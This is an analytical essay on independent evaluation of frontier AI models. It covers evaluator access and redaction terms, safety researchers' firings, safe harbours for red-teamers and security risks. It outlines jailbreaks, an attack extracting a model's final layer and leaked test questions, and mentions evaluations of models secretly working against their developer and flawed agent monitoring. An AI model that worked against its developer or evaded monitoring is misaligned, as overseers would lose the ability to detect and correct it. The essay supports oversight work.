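Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and direct access to employees, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Amodei compared the evaluators to government supervisors who work inside banks. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisors, Anthropic decides whom to admit and for how long.

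Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators employee-level access too, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

That month, evaluators published an open letter setting out their minimum conditions: independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

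### Anthropic's first embedded evaluators

On September 18 Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty will test models and their safeguards, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

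*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest. An unfavourable report by Faculty, which Accenture owns, could therefore put at risk both Anthropic's payments to Accenture and Accenture's income from those sales.

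Contracts already in use could prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. In June, for example, OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning text of GPT-5.6 Sol to help METR test the model. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, it required its communications and legal staff to approve the resulting post. METR (2026) disclosed this requirement at the top of the post.

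Two people familiar with the new negotiations told Reuters that, as of October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

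On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. In the first, which includes SecureBio, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may publicly challenge. The third, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. Anthropic said that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Faculty then had less freedom than the September pledge implied.

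Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company won't publish everything. Some information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

### OpenAI's November agreements

In a pilot that summer, from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

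On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The terms vary considerably:

| Agreement | Scope and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Office, company hardware and systems much like those of Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
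| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Limited to a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Tests of models, alignment and safeguards | Employee-like access planned; more limited in mid-October | Anthropic reserves approval for evaluators new to it |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against the company; four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two public reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
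| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests; six weeks | Selected models, tests, results, safety documents and approved researchers | No public results about models used only internally |
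| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also list the questions it could not assess.

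Information from employees is harder to publish. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could report this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose this and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. Readers might then suspect bad news, so OpenAI would have some reason to answer. But if a company often refused to confirm harmless claims too, readers could infer little from a refusal.

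Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Withholding information can limit Apollo's analysis as well as what it publishes, because Apollo can't describe the significance of evidence it has never seen.

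### How far the agreements match the pledges

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised. METR has the office space and equipment, Anthropic can't veto its findings, and METR can object publicly to a redaction. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that redactions are limited to areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. But an evaluator who can't see those architectural details may struggle to judge how much of a model's reasoning takes place outside the text that people can read.

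The heavy redactions in METR's November report do not break this agreement, because that project began earlier under different terms. But they show how much Anthropic will withhold when it has broad rights to do so. The first large report under the new terms will be a better test of the agreement.

OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and if an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the alignment assessment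 METR had proposed in October.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It described the agreements as a first phase and plans a longer project with Transluce in early 2027, with access to more models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors receive some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code and training data. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees.

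The projects could still find serious faults. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, and outsiders have rarely had access to such runs. But a narrow scope makes it hard to discover a problem that OpenAI didn't expect. Talking to employees outside the approved list is one way an evaluator might hear about such a problem.

### The three dismissals

On October 1, OpenAI said it had fired three people for mishandling "sensitive information", in work that partly involved an outside evaluator, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. They were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

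Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or put anything in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next.

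OpenAI gave its fullest reply on October 9, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising them. It declined to discuss the details.

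Outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers shared something they shouldn't have or OpenAI used vague confidentiality rules against inconvenient employees. Either way, colleagues who don't know what counted as a violation have a reason to tell evaluators less. A written list of what staff may discuss, with a named person to settle doubtful cases, would help honest employees and make real violations easier to prove.

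California's whistleblower law would probably not close this gap, because it doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the people to whom employees may safely report.

### Contracts that silence staff and users

OpenAI's confidentiality terms had already caused a dispute in 2024, when Vox revealed that the company had made departing employees choose between signing an agreement not to criticise it and risking the loss of their vested shares. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had removed it from recent exit documents, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*.

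Weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked companies to stop using such agreements to prevent criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators. Their letter, reproduced in Quartz's *Former OpenAI employees say AI companies pose 'serious risks'*, argues that ordinary whistleblower laws are insufficient because they focus on illegal conduct, and many AI risks are not yet regulated.

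Researchers with no special access are bound by the same terms of service as every other user. Developers commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or reverse-engineer a model. These rules help stop criminals, but a researcher looking for jailbreaks may have to break them. The company could then close the researcher's account or sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections for people who test AI models. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. It could, for example, let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for testers, or offer an independent appeal.

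The main objection to a safe harbour is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Vouching for researchers in advance reduces this risk, though it favours people at well-known institutions. Requiring researchers to report a flaw privately before publishing it also gives the company time to fix it. A safe harbour exposes few of a developer's secrets, because researchers use only the access that customers already have. For the same reason, it gives them no access to training runs or to models that the company uses only internally.

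### What each remedy protects and costs

Negotiators could limit redactions to a list of reasons, as Anthropic and METR have done. A short list protects customers' data and specific technical secrets while leaving the evaluator's conclusions intact. The list's value depends on how precise its categories are. "Customer data" is fairly clear, but a company could stretch "intellectual property" to cover almost any internal fact. Apollo's rule against removing a finding just because it is unfavourable is also hard to enforce, since unfavourable findings often contain confidential information.

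Developers lose very little by letting evaluators say what kind of evidence is missing and how much its absence affected their conclusions. Readers of METR's November report at least knew that they were missing most of the best evidence, but readers of the summer monitoring summary could not be sure they would have been told of such a gap.

Giving a regulator the full report would keep secrets from rivals while letting someone outside the company act on them. The public would have to trust the regulator's competence, and the regulator would need strict rules about its staff moving to industry. Companies may also resist handing over secrets that the government might later publish. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government could owe a pesticide maker compensation for revealing trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential, but owed nothing for data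 the company had submitted knowing the law allowed disclosure. Legislators who want some safety evidence published should therefore say so before companies submit it.

A cooling-off period, during which an evaluator cannot work with a rival developer, addresses developers' fear most directly, but it makes scarce experts less available. Suppose each evaluator spends four months at one developer and must then wait 12 months before working with another. An evaluation firm that wanted six people embedded at any time would need 24 if nobody returned to the same developer. Letting people return would reduce that number, but they might become too close to the developer. A ban only on taking a job at a rival would leave evaluators free to assess several developers, which METR had to do for its Frontier Risk Report. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from taking a new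 job, so such a ban might need legislation there.

A neutral referee could read a disputed passage and decide whether the public should see it, much as judges examine confidential documents privately. METR has partly played this role. METR (2025) found Anthropic's redactions to its first sabotage report justified on balance, and METR (2026) assessed the redactions to the next report against four criteria. But METR couldn't overrule Anthropic, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back isn't neutral. A referee would need a fixed fee, a short deadline and enough technical knowledge to tell a valuable method from an embarrassing result, and would be one more person who could leak the secret.

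Of these remedies, a referee would do the most to stop companies from misusing redactions, while a regulator would be more useful when the secrecy is justified but the danger still requires action. Neither would provide the evidence Cotra wants, which other researchers can examine. Publishing redacted passages after a delay would help, because methods lose commercial value as rivals discover them. However, a long delay could make the evidence useless for decisions about current models.

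Evaluators currently have to negotiate for any of these protections. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 letter, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. He wants laws to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now proposes embedded evaluators as one of five elements of federal legislation. Such a law would need to cover publication as well as access, because a developer that had to admit evaluators could still keep their findings from the public.

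## Security risks of access and disclosure

A leaked training method mostly costs its owner money. Other leaks could endanger people who have nothing to do with the company, and developers and governments give this as a reason to limit what outsiders see. They may have any of four dangers in mind:

- Thieves could use an evaluator's access to copy a model's weights. The people to keep out are criminals and foreign intelligence services.
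- A published report could teach readers how to build a weapon or get past a safeguard. The general public should not have such details, but a government biologist who checks the work may need them.
- A developer could train its model on an evaluator's test questions, by accident or on purpose. Here the developer is the one who must not see them.
- Disclosure could help a rival state catch up or plan an attack. Governments don't always agree on whether an ally's evaluators count as safe.

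### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a copy of a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

Studying a model closely reveals something about its weights, even to an evaluator who doesn't have a copy. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), white-box access carries the greatest security risk because seeing the model's internal values could help evaluators reconstruct parts of it.

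Shallower access can also expose part of a model's weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the company's ordinary paid interface, for less than $20. In the smaller model, that layer turns a list of 1,024 internal numbers into a score for each of roughly 50,000 possible next words. Once they had collected 1,024 sufficiently different sets of scores, every further set was a weighted sum of the earlier ones. From this they learned the length of the list, and they could use the scores to calculate the layer, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

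An attack that recovers only a model's final layer does not let anyone run the model. It is therefore a good reason to watch for unusual patterns of queries, but a weak reason to deny evaluators access to word probabilities.

The complete weights are harder to steal because they are so large. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. If evaluators work only on the developer's machines, and the developer lets only 1 gigabyte of data leave them each day, copying the model would take 2,000 days. A thief might shrink the file to a quarter of its size by storing the numbers less precisely, but copying it would still take 500 days. The limit would barely restrict honest evaluators, since 1 gigabyte holds more than 100 million words. But it works only if it covers every way data can leave the building, including on a disk in someone's bag.

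Evaluators also give spies more people to bribe or hack. Anthropic already has thousands of employees, so the six METR employees there add little risk, provided they use company hardware under the same rules. Sending the weights to a small nonprofit's own servers would be much riskier, because few nonprofits could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

### Details that help an attacker

Suppose testers find that a model gives correct advice on 70% of the steps needed to grow a dangerous virus. Legislators can use that figure, and publishing it would help a terrorist very little, but publishing the transcripts behind it might help a terrorist a great deal.

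*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators report enough for readers to interpret a result, judge its quality and, where feasible, replicate it. Of these goals, replication conflicts most with security, because a second team needs the test questions and the exact method.

Tiered reports are one way to reduce the security risks of disclosure. Everyone could read which risk the evaluators tested, how many questions they asked, how well human experts did, what access they had and what they concluded. Vetted researchers could also see the methods and some sample questions. Only government specialists and a few of the developer's safety staff would get the model's most dangerous answers in full.

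As with trade secrets, readers can't tell whether a redaction is justified or just suits the developer. Vetted researchers from another organisation could check, but each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, so the group with the fullest access has to stay small.

Developers already vary access to the models themselves in this way. Google planned to give trusted cyber defenders a version of Gemini 4 Argon without its cybersecurity restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*.

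### Flaws without a quick fix

Software security has long used coordinated disclosure to handle dangerous information. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to release a fix, and then publishes the details. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws, usually allows 90 days. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install it. The deadline matters because some companies would otherwise put off the fix indefinitely.

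Some flaws in AI products fit this system well. OpenAI could quickly fix the two that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent because they were ordinary software flaws. Jailbreaks are often harder to fix. The developer can block the exact wording of an attack, but a slightly different wording may still work because the weakness comes from how the model learned to respond.

A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, as some of the attacks Casper and colleagues describe did. If the finder publishes the jailbreak after only one company has fixed the problem, attackers can use it on the other companies' models. If a developer has released a model's weights, people can keep using the old version whatever the developer does.

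Dangerous knowledge is even harder to disclose safely. If an evaluator shows that a model can explain how to make a virus more infectious, the developer can add a filter, but a published report containing the explanation would remain just as dangerous.

Some flaws in ordinary computing have also been slow to fix. Researchers told Intel about the processor flaws known as Spectre and Meltdown in June 2017, and the public learned of them seven months later. Some of the fixes slowed computers down, and researchers kept finding new variants. Despite these difficulties, the companies coordinated and the details became public.

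AI evaluators could therefore keep most of the system but replace the single deadline. They could promptly announce that a serious flaw exists and which products it affects, as Project Zero began doing in 2025. They could publish the technical details once most of the affected developers had a defence, and permanently keep instructions for biological weapons out of public reports. Someone other than the developer would have to decide when a defence was good enough, because a developer could otherwise keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never fully fixing it.

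### The interruption of British testing

A model that can find unknown flaws in software creates a problem for governments because whoever gets it first can use it to repair their own systems or attack someone else's.

In 2025, American and British testers worked together on the safeguards of American models. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that developers gave them deep access to their systems. On June 12, 2026, however, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that Anthropic responded by suspending access for every customer. The restrictions were temporary.

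Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving AISI, the British testing institute, access to it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had been left out of a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AISI until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, in a story Business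 Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

This explanation does not fully account for AISI having tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier. Either American officials had already finished with that model, or the policy was less uniform than the official suggested. It is also unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it did, but Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations.

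By October 11 the White House had reversed its decision, according to the Telegraph. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a summit with King Charles III with helping to secure it. The White House's reasons are less clear, and CNA reported that a spokesperson for President Trump did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

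The only test known to have been lost is the pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.1. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model at its release. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three more models on September 22, but outsiders can't easily tell whether AISI tested them first. Narayan (2026) had said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that the government gives no running commentary on the models it tests. In November AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, so it had access to at least OpenAI's models again.

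The American government had a reasonable case for going first, because its officials could have used the time to find and repair weaknesses, as a software maker does before a researcher publishes a flaw. AISI's July exercise, in which agents attacked real targets, shows that a tester can also be a security risk, though the American officials did not publicly mention it.

However, the government could have asked for a head start of a fixed number of days, instead of an open-ended ban, and then let AISI begin. AISI had already found faults in American safeguards that developers later fixed, so keeping it out could leave Americans less safe too.

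RUSI objects mainly to how governments decide who gets access. The American executive order on voluntary pre-release access uses a classified threshold, so outsiders can't see which models it covers. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets out in published law when its AI Office may demand information or evaluate a model. RUSI accepts that there are good arguments for giving different groups different access, but wants to know who sets the criteria and how an excluded group can appeal.

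The argument for secrecy is stronger against a rival such as China. Stolen weights or training methods would help it directly, and in some models of technology races, news that a competitor is close leads both sides to take more risks. Test scores are more sensitive before a developer releases a model, because after release a rival state can run its own tests.

### Test questions in the training data

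Evaluators who test a model through its developer's interface have to send the developer their questions. Contracts can forbid the developer to store them, but a copy may still end up in a later model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models, as well as a finding that leaked questions inflate scores more in larger models.

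Leaked safety test questions can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 10% of harmful requests. If half of the test questions leak and the developer trains the model to refuse those, the model will give dangerous answers to only 5% of the test questions, even though its behaviour on other requests may not have changed.

Evaluators could keep a test secret from the developer by running the model on their own computers, but then the developer would have to give them the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a frontier model's weights for this purpose.

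### The double-blind evaluation

In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

The test ran in a secure enclave, protected hardware that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters the software. People elsewhere can compare this fingerprint with that of the software they agreed to, a check called attestation.

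An enclave normally protects one customer from the company that owns the computer, but in this case it also had to protect two users from each other. If both could read all the code, they could confirm that none of it copied their data, but the code also contains secrets. Each side can therefore hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions from an agreed list of basic operations, such as adding numbers, that cannot send anything out of the enclave.

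Trask and colleagues describe seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the questions and any code for analysing the answers.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud computer. That party can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed fingerprint and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each can give the other a mock model or mock test to practise on.
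5. Each uploads its code, with any secret parts hidden, and its encrypted weights or questions.
6. Each reviews the other's code. Software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions on the agreed list, and both sides then approve the run.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should receive them.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the nonprofit's software handled the submission, approval and running of the code. The main evaluator was AVERI, a research institute led by Miles Brundage. It used questions on weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these questions before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions about harmful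 content in Singapore.

AVERI encrypted its questions, decrypted the answers and graded them itself. It took no payment. MINT Research, summarising AVERI's own report on the pilot, says that AVERI gave Google a confidential account of the results.

The pilot went well beyond an earlier one from 2024, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. In the earlier test, Anthropic and AISI used GPT-2, a five-year-old open model, as a stand-in for Anthropic's own model, along with five rows of public data, so neither side risked exposing real secrets.

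### What the pilot could not guarantee

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had released a year earlier, was the cheapest model in its family and fitted on a single processor. The largest frontier models need many processors, and engineers would also have to protect the connections between them. Trask and colleagues name this as the next step.

The privacy of the questions was also less certain than the design implies. Some of the code that ran Gemini used Google's own functions, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore accepted that it could not inspect all the code or limit it to the agreed list. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

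An enclave's security normally depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not conspiring against the user. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer under test. There is no sign that Google looked at the questions, but AVERI still had to trust it to some extent. Using another company's cloud and an independent attestation service would reduce that dependence, though Google would then have to trust a competitor's computers with its weights.

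A dishonest developer could load an enclave with a better-behaved version of the model than the one customers use, so the evaluator would need some way to check that the weights match those in the public product.

Neither the evaluators nor Google published a safety score, so the pilot demonstrated a method but added nothing to what the public knows about Gemini. Hiding the questions from a developer can also make failures harder to fix, because the developer may struggle to reproduce them. AVERI could reveal a few failed questions and retire them from the test.

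Trask and colleagues estimated the extra computing overhead at less than 5%, based on earlier measurements by the chip maker Nvidia. Legal agreements and code review were the larger burden.

### Enclaves and the alternatives

A developer can also invite evaluators to its offices, admit only vetted people or show different readers different reports. Brundage and colleagues describe two further precautions. A clean room is an isolated physical or digital space for analysing sensitive material. A clean team is a group of people who see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. A clean team at the developer could, for example, handle an evaluator's questions without sharing them with the staff who train models.

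| | Stolen weights | Hazardous details | Leaked test questions | Help to a rival state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Much less likely, if the code is sound | The developer can't see questions or answers, but the evaluator could still publish them | Much less likely, if the code is sound | Protects weights, but not results that the evaluator publishes |
| On-site review | Much less likely, if data can't leave the machines | Reviewers can still remember what they read | No protection, since the developer can record the questions | Fewer copies of secret material |
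| Vetted staff | Fewer untrustworthy people, but hackers remain | Safer handling before publication | Some protection, if the developer uses a clean team | Fewer spies, but also fewer foreign experts |
| Tiered reports | No protection | Keeps recipes from the public | Protects questions only if the developer's copy omits them | Keeps sensitive findings from the public |

Enclaves suit tests with a fixed set of questions. They would have been of little use for most of the Hugging Face investigation, in which the reviewers kept asking for new data and talked to OpenAI's researchers. An on-site review is better for that kind of work, but it exposes the evaluator's methods to the developer. A thorough evaluation might use an enclave for its secret questions, on-site work for documents and interviews, and a tiered report at the end.

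Vetting can exclude trustworthy experts, as the June order made obvious. Much of the expertise in AI safety belongs to people who work outside their own country, and a rule based on nationality would exclude many of them. Checking individuals would be slower but more precise.

### When security justifies a refusal

For each of the four dangers, at least one arrangement greatly reduces the risk and still lets some outsider examine the model. Security is therefore a poor reason to refuse all scrutiny, though it can justify refusing a particular request, such as one for a copy of the weights on an evaluator's laptop or for permission to publish a jailbreak that still works on several companies' models. It can also justify a delay while defenders repair their systems.

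A refusal is more believable when it comes with an alternative. A developer that rejects one evaluator as insecure can name another it would accept, offer access on its own machines, or say when the danger should have passed. The White House's request to withhold models from AISI applied only until American tests were complete, but officials announced no completion date.

A safer arrangement, such as testing in an enclave, also has to be ready in time. SecureBio had four days to test OpenAI's Astra model, far too little time to negotiate legal terms and review the code for an enclave. Developers and evaluators would have to do most of that work before the model was finished, because offering an arrangement that could not be set up in time would amount to refusing access.
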